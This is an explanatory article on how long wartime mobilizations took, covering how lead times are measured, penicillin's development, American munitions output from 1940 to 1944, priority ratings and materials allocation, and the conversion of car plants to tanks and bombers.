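# Lead times of wartime industrial and scientific mobilization

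## What a mobilization lead time is and how it is measured

In industrial mobilization, a state redirects factories, materials, workers and scientists to something it urgently needs. It may need more of a gun it already has, or a weapon or medicine that does not exist yet. The best-documented cases come from the Second World War, when the United States converted a civilian economy to munitions production and put its scientists to work on radar, the atomic bomb and penicillin. Governments tried something similar after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, during the Covid-19 pandemic and, since 2022, to supply Ukraine with artillery shells. AI now raises the question of whether a state could redirect chips, data centres and researchers quickly enough to matter.

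A mobilization lead time is the time from a stated starting point to a stated result. In all of the historical cases, months or years passed before the product existed in useful quantity. A lead time is of little use unless both the starting point and the result are given. For penicillin, three years and sixteen years are both correct, depending on which are chosen.

### From trigger to effect

Six dates mark the course of a mobilization.

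- The trigger is the event or warning that prompts it, such as the fall of France in June 1940.
- The decision comes when someone with the power to do so orders the work.
- The funded start is the date on which money and authority for full-scale work are in hand.
- First usable output is the first item that could serve its purpose in the field. A prototype does not count.
- Scale is the output rate or total that the program set out to reach, or its peak if it set none.
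- The effect on events comes when the output changes what happens: a battle goes differently, or fewer soldiers fall ill.

The funded start can come long after the decision. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) gives the dates for the American wartime research effort. On 12 June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took a proposal for a National Defense Research Committee to President Roosevelt, who approved it. The committee formally existed by 27 June and met on 2 July, but its first-year budget was only $6.2 million, from the president's discretionary funds. A year later Roosevelt folded it into a larger body funded by Congress, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The OSRD's budget was $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43, more than twenty times the committee's budget two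 years earlier.

Output and effect can also happen at different times. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, describes atabrine, a German antimalarial drug that American firms had copied and sold since the early 1930s. The drug already existed at the trigger, and the delay came from finding out how to use it. Many feared that it was too toxic to rely on, so the wartime program went through more than 14,000 compounds in search of something better. Its own trials eventually showed that atabrine was safe enough at the right dose. General MacArthur in effect ordered its use in 1943, and by 1944 malaria among the troops had fallen sharply.

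### Why output follows an S-shaped curve

To see where the shape comes from, suppose a government orders ten identical plants and breaks ground on one each month. Each plant takes 18 months to build and equip. Its output then rises steadily over six months to the full rate of 100 units a month, partly because of the learning curve, the fall in labour or time per unit as workers and managers gain experience.

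The program produces nothing for the first 18 months. It reaches a tenth of its full monthly rate at month 21, half at month 25½, nine-tenths at month 30 and the full rate at month 33. On a graph, the monthly rate forms a stretched S: flat while the plants are under construction, steep while many of them are increasing output together, and flat again once the last one is running at full speed. The program's lead time can therefore be correctly stated in at least three ways: 18 months to the first unit, 25½ months to half the planned rate, or 33 months to the full rate.

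If the government spends twice as much and builds twenty plants, two a month, the top of the curve doubles in height, but the first unit still arrives at month 18. This is time-to-build, the delay set by constructing plants, making tools and training workers, which more money shortens only in part. (The evidence for it comes mainly from American munitions production between 1940 and 1944.)

Real programs often level off early because they run short of one input, the limiting factor, which sets the pace of the whole program. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons on 29 July 1941 that Britain's census listed between 200 and 300 kinds of machine tool, and that a shortage of certain precision types kept many of the others idle (Hansard, 1941). People who saw idle machine tools in garages and small firms wrote to their Members of Parliament, but moving those tools into the war factories would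 not have increased output.

The classic tool for directing scarce inputs is the priority rating, a government mark on an order that obliges suppliers to fill it before lower-rated ones. Its weakness is that the holder of the top rating can take the whole supply, leaving nothing for needs that rank lower but are still indispensable. Churchill told the House of Commons that Britain had by then largely switched to allocation, which gave each department a set share of labour, materials and facilities.

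Churchill is also credited with a rule of thumb for the whole S-curve, though its wording varies. Under this rule, munitions production takes four years, yielding practically nothing in the first, not much in the second, a great deal in the third and more than enough in the fourth. The invented program above roughly follows this pattern, making nothing in its first year, about 760 units in its second, about 9,700 in its third and 12,000 in its fourth.

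Churchill's July 1941 speech offers a comparison that can test the rule, though it does not state the rule itself. He said that British output of warlike stores had peaked in the fourteenth quarter of the First World War, which falls in the fourth year, as the rule predicts, and that Britain had matched that level by the seventh quarter of the new war, in under two years. The claim needs some caution, because he was defending his government against critics and gave no absolute figures, since the Germans would read them. Even taken at face value, it hardly refutes the rule, because Britain had begun its four years before September 1939. He said in the same speech that the Admiralty had kept its factories alive between the wars with its own orders, and that the Air Ministry had spent many years building up an aircraft industry. This is consistent with the official history of British war production,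 in which the chapter *From Pearl Harbor to Victory in Europe* reports that the programs of 1939, 1940 and 1941 were all based on the assumption that the armed forces would reach their planned strength soon after the end of 1941.

### Penicillin, 1928 to 1945

Penicillin shows how much a measured lead time depends on the dates chosen. Alexander Fleming, a physician at St Mary's Hospital in London, found in 1928 that a mould produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. In Sampat's account, the next step came in 1939, when Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford took up the substance and became the first to purify it. The group could not make enough for human testing or interest British companies in helping. In the summer of 1941, Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States.

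There they met the chairman of the Committee on Medical Research, OSRD's medical branch, who promised to help. In October Bush called in four drug companies, Merck, Pfizer, Lederle and Squibb, and asked them to pool what they knew. Only Merck was willing, though it worried about antitrust law. At another meeting in December, Merck agreed to share its information if the Justice Department allowed it, and the others agreed at least to make periodic reports. Merck and Squibb signed a formal agreement in 1942, and Pfizer joined them that year.

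Chester Keefer, the physician known as the "penicillin czar", recalled in a passage that Sampat reprints that in the summer of 1941 the country did not have enough penicillin to treat one patient. By the spring of 1942 it had enough for one. A year later the first group of wounded men returning from the Pacific received it. In March 1944 Pfizer opened its deep-tank plant in Brooklyn, which grew the mould in large stirred tanks instead of bottles and usually counts as the first large plant of its kind. By D-Day, in June 1944, there was enough penicillin for the American forces and their allies, and a moderate amount for civilians. The government stopped rationing the drug in 1945.

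The table gives the lead time from each start to each end. "Summer" counts as July and "spring" as April. Where a source gives only the year, the lead time is the difference in calendar years.

| Start | One patient (spring 1942) | Wounded soldiers (spring 1943) | First large deep-tank plant (March 1944) | Supply for the armed forces (June 1944) | End of rationing (1945) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
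| Fleming's discovery (1928) | 14 years | 15 years | 16 years | 16 years | 17 years |
| Oxford work (1939) | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Approach to the United States (summer 1941) | 9 months | 21 months | 32 months | 35 months | about 4 years |
| Second company meeting (December 1941) | 4 months | 16 months | 27 months | 30 months | 3 to 4 years |

The answers range from four months to seventeen years. For a government that has a promising laboratory result and wants to know when its army will have the product, the best single figure is probably the 35 months from the approach to the United States to D-Day. The first usable output, meaning something that serves its purpose in the field, came in 1943 with the treatment of the wounded from the Pacific. The treatment of the 1942 patient was closer to a prototype.

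Sampat's own summary gives an earlier date than Keefer's, with natural penicillin meeting both military and civilian needs in 1943. Keefer's dates look more reliable because he was close to the distribution of the drug, and the government would have had little reason to ration penicillin until 1945 if everyone could have had it in 1943.

Penicillin has no clear funded start. The four companies declined OSRD contracts and paid for the research themselves, possibly because they disliked the patent terms or feared government control. The Committee on Medical Research mostly coordinated the work, though it also bought penicillin for the clinical trials. The War Production Board, the agency that ran American industrial mobilization, later corresponded with 175 possible producers, selected 20, and helped them with construction and supplies. The government built some of the plants itself. December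 1941 is a reasonable proxy for the funded start.

The 35 months were also longer than technically necessary. In 1943 Bush complained in a letter that the companies had not made their manufacturing processes generally available, and that a complete exchange would have sped things up. Albert Elder, who coordinated the War Production Board's penicillin program, thought the same when he looked back in 1970. Neither man estimated how much time the secrecy added.

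### Where the measurements go wrong

The choice of start date distorts lead times the most, because it is easy to make without noticing. An author who wants to show what a determined government can do will count from the latest defensible date. For American programs this is usually Pearl Harbor, which gives penicillin a lead time of thirty months. But OSRD was already five months old by then, and its predecessor had placed more than 200 research contracts in its first year. Counting from Fleming's discovery of penicillin instead suits an author who wants to show that science cannot be hurried. A sensible remedy is to report the trigger and the funded start separately, and to say when the funded start is a guess.

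Work done before the crisis causes a related error, because it shortens the measured lead time without being counted in it. Two years after the Committee on Medical Research began its work on influenza, the United States could produce ten million doses of vaccine for the Army. Researchers had isolated the virus, learned to grow it and shown that a vaccine was feasible before the war, so the two years covered only raising the yield, testing the product and manufacturing it. The anthrax work fell short of wartime needs, which Sampat attributes to the lack of prewar research. Edwin Cohn, a physical chemist at Harvard, tested human serum albumin as a blood substitute in early 1941, and doctors were giving it to casualties of Pearl Harbor that December. He had spent years before that on the chemistry of proteins, with no particular clinical use in mind.

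OSRD's leaders believed that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that in an emergency one has to use the knowledge at hand (Gross and Sampat, 2021, *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*). Wartime lead times are therefore a poor guide to how long a problem will take to solve when its basic science is still missing.

People also tend to remember only the projects that worked. The Committee on Medical Research preferred another route to penicillin, which was to work out the molecule's structure and make it chemically. The committee thought this the surer path to mass production and put more money into this approach, with nine firms, two universities and a government laboratory working on it. The effort produced nothing useful during the war. Chloroquine, which became a revolutionary malaria treatment soon afterwards, got the committee's attention too late to help the troops.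 Both lead times are known only to have been longer than the war, so both projects tend to drop out of lists of what crash programs achieved. Leaving out these slow projects makes mobilization look faster than it was. In 1941 nobody knew which route to penicillin would succeed, so a forecast made then would have had to cover both.

Gross and Sampat end their 2021 paper by asking whether there are failed crisis programs to learn from. Synthetic penicillin is an obvious candidate, and other programs failed or ran late. But the surviving record is weighted toward successes. In their later paper, Gross and Sampat warn that much of the history of OSRD comes from the people who ran it, some of whom had policies to promote.

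### More of the same, conversion and invention

Lead times also differ because the tasks differ. The simplest task is to make more of something already known to work. For example, Churchill told the Commons that British factories had made more than twice as many field guns in the latest three months as in the three months after Dunkirk. In such cases, the delay consists of time-to-build and whatever the limiting factor adds to it.

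Conversion means switching plants, tools and workers from civilian goods to war goods. The building and workforce already exist, which can save much of the construction time, but the tools, layout and skills are for a different product. The time saved depends on how much of the old factory can be used to make the new product.

A mobilization that depends on an invention may never succeed. Where the uncertainty is about design and not basic science, a state can save some time by taking risks. Churchill said in the same Hansard record that an aircraft took five or six years from conception to completion in peacetime. In wartime, Britain ordered aircraft in quantity from the drawing board or on the basis of a pilot model, and accepted broken production runs when a type failed. A crash program like this accepts waste, duplication and high cost in order to finish sooner. A common form is at-risk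 production, which means manufacturing a product, or building the plant for it, before anyone knows whether the product works.

Penicillin is hard to classify under these headings. By 1941 the drug existed and the Oxford group knew what it could do, but nobody knew how to make it in bulk. Its 35-month lead time covers both inventing a manufacturing process and building an industry, which partly overlapped.

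## American munitions production, 1940–1944

In May 1940, as German armies overran France and the Low Countries, the United States had very few munitions. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, reports that the Army held just under 12,000 500-pound bombs and about 4,300 1,000-pound bombs. It went on to buy more than 33 million bombs by August 1945. In July 1940 the whole American munitions industry could make 12 tons of TNT a day. At its peak, one wartime plant in West Virginia averaged 125 tons a day.

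The fall of France triggered the American program, which was funded within weeks. In June 1940 the Army adopted a $6 billion Munitions Program to equip 1.2 million men and to build enough factories to equip four million, with a target date of October 1941. Planners expected industrial mobilization to take about 18 months. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* dates the peak of war production to November 1943, 41 months after funding began and 23 months after Pearl Harbor.

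### Money, foreign orders and new plants

Congress began raising military spending before France fell. The Ordnance Department, the Army branch that bought weapons and ammunition, spent $25 million in the 1938 fiscal year and around $150 million in 1940. Budgets were growing faster than the services could spend them. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, said in July 1940 that the Army had gone almost twenty years with plenty of time and hardly any money, and now had money but no time. By Pearl Harbor the Army had received more than $34 billion, more than the United States had spent on the whole of the First World War.

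Britain and France had started buying earlier. In 1938 their orders for American aircraft were five times as large as those of the American government, and they also paid for new engine factories. American firms still needed about two years to fill these orders, and by May 1940 they had delivered only a fraction of the aircraft. The orders came too late for France, but they gave the aircraft industry a head start on its own government's program. But once the United States was rearming, Allied orders competed with the Army's for the same materials.

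Few civilian factories could make explosives or load shells, so the Ordnance Department paid for new ammunition plants and hired private companies to run them. It chose the companies for their management and finances and did not require experience with explosives, so Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble loaded bombs and shells. The first contract, for a $26 million powder plant, went to the chemical company DuPont in the summer of 1940. By the end of that year, work had begun on 22 plants. By the end of 1941, about 18 months after funding began, at least one ammunition plant of every essential type was running. According to Hacker, the War Department had completed 57 percent of its new plant construction when the United States entered the war, and the main phase of building ended in the summer of 1942.

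New plants competed with existing ones for money and materials, so building them first meant less output in 1940 and 1941, but far more in 1943. Before Pearl Harbor, critics attacked the Army for building more powder and shell-loading plants when it had not yet made full use of the old ones. Germany had instead pushed more weapons out of the factories it had. The American approach only made sense for a country that could wait, and the United States could because two oceans and several fighting allies gave it time.

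### How fast output rose

The War Production Board kept a monthly index of munitions output. It added up aircraft, ships, guns, ammunition, vehicles, communications equipment and other supplies, each valued at a fixed price, usually that of August 1943. Fixed prices kept inflation out of the index, but it could not fully reflect improvements in the weapons.

*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) lists employment in the munitions industry and output per worker for selected months. Output per worker is the output index divided by employment, so multiplying it by employment gives the approximate level of output.

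| Month | Months since June 1940 | Munitions workers | Output (December 1943 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1940 | 3 | 4.4 million | 5 |
| September 1941 | 15 | 6.1 million | 15 |
| September 1942 | 27 | 8.4 million | 59 |
| September 1943 | 39 | 10.2 million | 91 |
| December 1943 | 42 | 10.3 million | 100 |
| June 1944 | 48 | 9.6 million | 88 |
| December 1944 | 54 | 9.1 million | 92 |

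The attack on Pearl Harbor came three months after the date in the table's second row. Output did not rise steeply until January 1942, so at the time of the attack it was probably between a sixth and a fifth of its peak. It passed half of its peak around July 1942, 25 months after the funded start but only seven months after Pearl Harbor, and had reached about two-thirds by December 1942. Measuring from Pearl Harbor rather than from the funded start accounts for most of the American mobilization's apparent speed.

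Between September 1941 and September 1942, output quadrupled while employment rose by 38 percent, so output per worker nearly tripled. Aircraft makers, for example, had hired inexperienced people ahead of demand and assigned skilled workers to train them, which held down output per worker until the training was over and new plants opened.

The annual totals fit the rule of thumb credited to Churchill. Munitions output, valued at 1943 costs, was $2.8 billion in 1940, $8.5 billion in 1941, $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943. The monthly peak had passed by 1944, but output stayed close to it all year, so the annual total rose to $61.3 billion.

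### What was ready before the fall of France

The 41 months would have been longer without earlier planning. A 1920 law made the assistant secretary of war responsible for planning industrial mobilization, and his staff identified about 1,200 items that would be hardest to obtain in wartime. By 1940 Army planners had surveyed 30,000 firms. Gropman reports that more than 90 percent of the ordnance contracts the Army negotiated went to surveyed firms. This is limited evidence that the surveys helped, since a list that long would have included most of the capable suppliers anyway.

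The Army also placed educational orders, which were small purchases meant to teach a factory to make a military product. Congress first funded them in 1938. Procurement officers estimated that the Army received goods and manufacturing equipment worth about 85 percent of the price, and that the other 15 percent paid for training the plant's staff. Winchester, the rifle maker, estimated that its educational order brought production of the M1 rifle forward by a year. As the contractor, Winchester may have been optimistic, but the order was still a cheap way to shorten the lead time.

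The Navy was further ahead than the Army. It had been building since the mid-1930s, and in 1938 Congress authorized a further expansion of the fleet by about a fifth. The Army's own arsenals could supply about 5 percent of its wartime needs, and in 1939 around 80 percent of their machine tools were more than 18 years old.

The Depression had also left a reserve of unemployed workers. Gropman notes that about five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941, after eighteen months of rearmament. Munitions plants could therefore hire many people without taking them from other factories, and consumer spending rose during the war. Gropman puts the growth of total industrial output from 1941 to 1944 at 45 percent, only a little more than the 38 percent in the peacetime recovery of 1921 to 1924. Munitions output could grow much faster than total output because existing industry,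 above all the car makers, switched to war work and because the government paid for new plants.

### Six agencies in four years

The Army planned for a single administrator to take charge of the economy on the day war broke out. Roosevelt rejected this plan and created a series of agencies instead. Unions, farm groups and many of his own supporters distrusted the plan, he faced an election in 1940, and he did not want to give anyone else so much power.

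| Agency | Created | Role and weakness |
|---|---|---|
| War Resources Board | August 1939 | Reviewed the Army's plan; Roosevelt dissolved it in November |
| National Defense Advisory Commission | May 1940 | Seven advisers with no formal leader and no authority |
| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | Two heads, one from business and one from labour; weak control over civilian production |
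| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | Set policy for scarce materials; overlapped with the Office of Production Management |
| War Production Board | January 1942 | Broad legal powers, but it left purchasing to the Army and Navy |
| Office of War Mobilization | May 1943 | Could settle disputes between agencies, with the president's full support |

Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears, ran the War Production Board. Within a few months he had agreed to let the Army and Navy place orders without the board's prior approval. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that he had much choice, because the board had too few staff to judge the huge number of contracts, but the decision took away his main means of controlling production. James Byrnes, who headed the Office of War Mobilization, started with a staff of ten, while Nelson's board had some 20,000. Byrnes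 had far more influence than Nelson because Roosevelt told the other agencies that Byrnes's decisions were final.

### How priority ratings lost their value

American priority ratings ran from A-1, the highest, down through B and C. The system broke down because nobody had a reason to give a low rating. An official who rated a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it ran late. Main contractors could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and they too chose A-1.

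Once most orders carried the top rating, A-1, a steel mill could no longer use it to decide which to fill first. Contractors called the rating a "hunting license" because it gave them the right to look for materials but no assurance of finding them. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added higher ratings such as AAA, but each new top grade stopped working once too many orders carried it.

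Allocating fixed shares of materials would first require estimates of how much each program needed, and the estimates were poor. Military planners had estimated that supporting an army of four million for two years would take 25,000 tons of copper. Gropman gives the real requirement as nearly one million tons and Hacker as almost ten million, so the estimate was too low by a factor of roughly forty or more.

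In 1942 the War Production Board tried to collect better information through the Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks, and the board decided how much material each could buy. The plan took the power to rate orders for raw materials away from the main contractors. But the board did not have enough trained staff to make decisions for so many firms and materials.

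### The feasibility dispute of 1942

Better priority ratings could not have helped if total orders exceeded what the economy could produce. In May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, a figure the military thought unachievable. In the autumn of 1941 his officials drew up the Victory Program, the first estimate of everything needed to defeat Germany, Italy and Japan. They expected the program to cost $150 billion and to be complete in the spring of 1944. After Pearl Harbor the president asked for as many planes, tanks, guns and ships as the country could produce, and the services ordered accordingly.

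Excessive production targets can reduce output. Simon Kuznets, an economist who worked on measuring national output, may have been the first to identify this problem, in a memo of March 1942. If ten plants each receive nine-tenths of the parts they need, all ten may fail to finish a weapon on time. Steel used to build a surplus factory is also unavailable for ships. In July 1942 shortages of steel plate, valves and turbines forced a cut in the shipbuilding program.

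The Army suspected that the War Production Board was protecting civilian comfort. General Brehon Somervell, the head of Army supply, tried to put the board under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The board had the authority to call for cuts, but its members could rarely agree on them. In the autumn of 1942, the services finally accepted a smaller program for 1943.

The economists were right about 1942 and 1943, but the main error in many of the targets was the date. American factories made more than 96,000 aircraft in 1944, almost twice the figure that had seemed absurd in 1940. The Victory Program called for 215 Army divisions and only 89 were formed, but the Army estimated that the United States also sent its allies enough equipment for another 101.

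### Did the Controlled Materials Plan speed up production?

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker at the War Production Board, led work on the Controlled Materials Plan, a new system that rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. The board announced it in November 1942, began a trial in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. Seven agencies, including the War Department and the Navy, told the board how much metal they needed. The board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a share. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed part of theirs on to subcontractors. Every allotment had a number that served as a ration ticket at the mill.

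This removed the main cause of priorities inflation. An official could put an A-1 rating on any number of contracts, but could not give out more steel than the agency had received.

The traditional account treats the plan as the turning point. In 1951 the journalist Eliot Janeway argued for this view by noting that the country produced a little over $30 billion of munitions in 1942, without the plan, and almost $60 billion in 1943, with it. Most later histories agreed with him, including an earlier book by Rockoff.

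Landon-Lane and Rockoff object that annual figures don't show the timing. Munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak on the monthly index when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. War output rose by only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of that year, according to Kuznets's quarterly estimates. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also see the plan as a retreat from central control, because it covered fewer materials than its predecessor and left most decisions about individual firms to the agencies and contractors.

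They tested the timing formally. For most categories, they looked for the date when the average monthly change in output shifted most clearly. They then repeated the search with a method that allows for several breaks. Both methods found two breaks in total munitions output, in January 1942 and December 1943. Output rose by 0.65 index points a month before the first break and by 4.35 points a month between the two, then fell by 0.77 points a month. The total showed no break in April or July 1943. Ammunition was the only separate category that began to rise faster between the two breaks, in February 1943, before the trial had started.

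Data on metal supplies support the same conclusion. Copper production peaked in June 1943, just before the plan became compulsory, and aluminium production peaked that October. Both then fell because orders fell. In the third quarter of 1943 the agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel the board had allotted to them. If steel had still been severely short, they would presumably have passed on all of it.

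In another, less conclusive test, Landon-Lane and Rockoff compared monthly growth in output from January 1942 to the peak with the number of unemployed and with whether the plan was in force. Output grew faster when there were more unemployed workers to hire, which supports the view that slack mattered. The plan's estimated effect on total munitions was an extra 1.16 percentage points of growth a month, but the uncertainty range runs from about minus 4 to plus 7 points, so the test cannot rule out a large effect. They acknowledge that the estimates are imprecise and that the positive estimates in most categories are weak evidence in the plan's favour.

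They also consider whether the plan helped in ways that the output index would miss. They think it unlikely that the plan prevented a later collapse, because a factory with trained workers and secure supplies can usually keep up its rate. Any early response by firms to the board's announcement was more likely to be hoarding, because they expected steel to be rationed. The plan might also have saved labour or materials. In the shipyards of the Maritime Commission, the agency that built merchant ships, output per hour rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and the peak. They treat this as the most the plan could have contributed there, and think long production runs explain most of it. In aircraft production, where productivity kept rising for several quarters, the timing alone does not rule out some effect.

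The best defence of central control is that it shaped what the country produced, which an index of total output does not measure. A surplus tank raises the index even if the Army needed a locomotive more. Gropman credits the plan with controlling what was built and when, by releasing or withholding materials. He describes locomotive plants that switched to tanks and truck plants that switched to aircraft, which left shortages of locomotives and trucks. The historian Alan Milward argued that without the plan there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. If so, the plan mattered to the invasions of 1944 even though it did little for total output.

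The case for central control is also broader than one plan. Gropman (1996) argues in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that a more efficient mobilization could have produced more munitions more quickly and perhaps ended the war sooner. The historian Paul Koistinen, a severe critic of the mobilization, considers the plan important as one part of a larger system, and blames Nelson for failing to control either the industrialists on his staff or the military. Mark Wilson, another historian, stresses how much the result depended on public money and publicly owned plants. None of this conflicts with the monthly figures. A stronger agency in 1940 or 1941 might have stopped civilian production earlier and avoided some surplus factories. Nobody can test this directly, because Roosevelt did not create such an agency until May 1943, after most of the growth had happened.

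Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush. The government offered good prices and took most of the risk, and firms and workers rushed in. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, had drawn criticism for expanding too slowly, but it started building when the government offered contracts with substantial profits and little risk. This account still gives the state a large role, since the government paid for the boom, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether detailed control of materials mattered.

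Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the slow start may simply reflect the time needed to build plants. The dates fit this explanation, since the first full set of ammunition plants was running by January 1942, 18 to 19 months after the funded start. But their tests cannot separate this from the political effect of Pearl Harbor, which came a month earlier and made it possible to end civilian car production in February. Both probably mattered. A shell-loading plant took nine months to build on average, so one ordered the day after the attack would have opened around September 1942. By then munitions output had reached 59 percent of its peak, and nearly all of that growth must have come from plants begun before the attack and from existing factories that took on more war work.

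## Converting car plants and building Liberty ships

Car plants looked more promising for war work than any other existing American factories. In 1940 the industry employed about 516,000 people and sold 3.7 million vehicles, and its engineers knew far more about mass production than the armed forces did. It also used more steel, rubber, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry, so its cars competed with weapons for materials. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) reports that only 8 percent of the industry's workers had moved to defence production in 1940.

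### From a voluntary cut to a ban

William Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to help run the government's production effort, had little power to give his old industry orders. On 17 April 1941 he called the car makers together and proposed that they build 20 percent fewer passenger cars for six months, starting on 1 August. They largely agreed. The cut was temporary and measured against the record output of the previous 12 months, so they would lose few sales. The final terms cut production by 21.5 percent at Ford, General Motors and Chrysler and by 15 percent at medium-sized companies, and exempted small ones.

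The agency responsible for prices and civilian supply thought this was far too little. It announced a compulsory cut of 50 percent without consulting Knudsen's staff. After a long argument between the two agencies, Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43 percent for the year from August 1941 to July 1942, though one official history puts this cut at 50 percent. The car makers expected the cuts and raised output while they still could, and the steel mills hurried to supply them, so for a few months the prospect of a cut probably increased the amount of steel going into cars.

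The bargaining ended after the attack on Pearl Harbor. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the new War Production Board ordered the car industry to stop making passenger cars once it had filled its January quotas. By July, an estimated 95.1 percent of the industry was doing war work.

### Stopping cars and starting weapons

The rise to 95 percent in the six months after the order may overstate the speed of conversion, because a share can rise without any increase in war work. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, of whom 300 make gun parts and 700 make cars. If the owner stops making cars and sends home all but 16 of the car workers, 95 percent of the remaining workforce is on war work, but the factory makes only as many gun parts as before.

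Wanek reports that the car industry's war work grew by 46 percent in the first two months after the ban. New machine tools took six to twelve months to arrive, so most of this growth must have come from contracts and equipment already in place, helped by the workers and floor space that the ban released. In July 1942, when the car industry was almost fully converted by the 95 percent measure, national munitions output had only just passed half of its eventual peak.

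Stopping civilian output took a few weeks once someone had the authority to order it. That point came nine months after Knudsen's first proposal and 19 months after the funded American program began in June 1940. Starting military output took much longer, and most of the work came before the ban. An AI forecast that used the six months as its conversion time would omit nearly all of this preparation.

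Wanek thinks an earlier ban on car production would have helped, and blames the delay for shortages of steel and steel alloys that held back tank production in 1942. Knudsen's office hesitated because it did not know how much the armed forces would need, and it feared putting car workers out of a job before there were defence contracts to employ them. The fear about jobs seems justified, since millions of workers were still unemployed at the end of 1941 and the shortage was of tools. The case for delay is weaker for materials, because steel that went into cars in the summer of 1941 could have gone into tanks or new factories.

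An earlier ban on car production would also have changed what the car makers wanted. A Senate committee under Harry Truman noted that they did not revise their view of how much of their plant could be converted until they could no longer make cars.

### Why conversion was slower than planned

Army planners between the wars assumed that spare civilian capacity could supply 90 percent of the Army's munitions and would be easy to adapt. Most of these planners were officers with little experience of industry. They were roughly right about jeeps and trucks, which were similar enough to cars that many companies could make them in existing buildings, but wrong about tanks, aircraft and aircraft engines. By October 1941 the car companies were planning to do 62 percent of their defence work in new plants that the government paid for, and only 38 percent in converted ones.

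Early estimates of how much of the industry's plant could be adapted ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the companies' own figures at the low end. Some of the obstacles were physical. Large weapons needed huge reinforced buildings, which few car companies had, and a tank required a different factory layout and many more machine tools than a car. But the companies also had commercial reasons to give low figures. *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot 2001), a history of the Detroit tank plant, notes that Chrysler had idle capacity in 1940 and preferred to save it for future cars. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later testified that the car makers had supplied inaccurate data on what could be converted. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they did so deliberately.

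Machine tools (the lathes, milling machines and other equipment that cut and shape metal) were harder to find than floor space. A car plant had thousands of them, but many were useless for weapons. Ford had to design 8,128 new tools to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for the engine plant it ran in Chicago, and had only three-quarters of them in late 1943.

Most of the country's machine tools came from about 200 small firms, which averaged fewer than 100 employees. Many hesitated to expand because they feared going bankrupt if orders stopped. Contractors made the delay worse by ordering tools only after settling the main contract and by hoarding tools that other plants needed.

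The government responded by taking on the risk. In August 1940 it set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which financed new plants and their equipment. The corporation also bought machine tools for a common pool before any factory had asked for them. It made its first large purchase, worth $235 million, in May 1941. If delivery took six to twelve months, those tools would have arrived between November 1941 and May 1942, which fits the steep rise in munitions output from January 1942.

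Even a fully equipped factory could lose months when the armed forces changed the design. The 372 modifications to the initial design of Ford's B-24 bomber took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. The retooling alone was equivalent to a year's work for nearly 120 people at 48 hours a week. A change to the nose turret in 1943 took another 53,000 engineering hours and 208,000 retooling hours. Ford responded by building aircraft in blocks. It finished a fixed number to the old design while it prepared the tools for the next version, then introduced all the changes together. This kept the line moving but meant that Ford knowingly built some aircraft to an outdated design.

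### The Detroit tank plant and Willow Run

The two best-known symbols of the car industry's conversion were new factories built on open land. Chrysler and Ford mainly converted their management and engineering to war production.

When Knudsen asked Chrysler to make tanks in 1940, its engineers had never seen one. They brought back the blueprints of the newest model, the M2A1, from an Army arsenal in Illinois and built a full-size wooden copy in four and a half weeks. The Army and Chrysler signed a contract on 15 August 1940. The government would pay $21 million to build and equip a plant on farmland north of Detroit, and Chrysler would run it and sell the tanks for $33,500 each. *American Tanks* (United Press Association, 1940), a press dispatch from the same day, said that the plant would start work within thirteen months and employ nearly 5,000 people.

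Ground preparation began on 11 September. Chrysler worked on the plant, its equipment and the tank at the same time. TACOM's *Supporting Our Troops. Defending Our Nation* (2014), a history by the Army command that grew out of the wartime tank program, dates the plant's completion to January 1941. Bos and Talbot describe workers moving in heavy machinery late that month, before the last wall was up. The Army had decided the M2A1 was obsolete, so the engineers had to start again with a larger tank, the M3. Chrysler drove its pilot M3 on 11 April 1941 and showed the first tanks to the public on 24 April, about five months ahead of the schedule in the press dispatch.

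The plant was still far from full production on the day of the ceremony, when it had 230 hourly workers. By late 1942 it had almost 5,400. It had shipped 500 tanks by early December 1941. After Pearl Harbor the government asked for 1,000 a month, but the most the plant delivered in a month was 907, in December 1942.

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, west of Detroit, took longer at nearly every step. The table uses the dates that histories of the plant usually give. Ford promised in its publicity to build a bomber an hour, but the plant approached that rate only in 1944, when it was making more than 400 a month.

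| Step | Detroit tank plant | Willow Run |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or official go-ahead | August 1940 | early 1941 |
| Ground-breaking | September 1940 | spring 1941 |
| First unit | April 1941 | September 1942 |
| Highest monthly output | December 1942 | spring 1944 |
| Go-ahead to first unit | 8 months | about 19 months |
| Go-ahead to highest output | 28 months | about 3 years |

The comparison somewhat overstates the tank plant's performance. Its first tank was a pilot model, so the first usable output probably came later in 1941. The M3 also had serious flaws, and the plant replaced it with the M4 Sherman in July 1942.

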